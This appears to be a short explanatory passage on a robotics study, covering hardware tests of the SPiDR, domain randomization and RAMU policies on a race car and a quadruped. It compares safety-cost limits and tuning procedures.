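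The researchers tested each policy on hardware, with five trials on a remote-controlled race car and ten on a Unitree Go1 quadruped. The quadruped's cost counted the time steps with a joint close to the end of its range. SPiDR kept the average cost within the limit on both robots. Domain randomization met the limit in simulation but greatly exceeded it on both robots. It also did worse at the race car's task, because its faster policies overshot the target. Under RAMU, the risk-measure method of Queeney and Benosman, the quadruped followed the commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the others. As and colleagues attribute this mainly to RAMU's training in a single simulator.

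The comparison favours SPiDR in one respect, because its final policy has benefited from hardware data. The recommended procedure starts with a large penalty weight and lowers it until the cost measured on the real robot is close to the limit. On the race car, the researchers also gave domain randomization a stricter limit in simulation. This reduced the real cost but did not bring it within the original limit, even with a simulated limit of zero, which the learner failed to meet in training.
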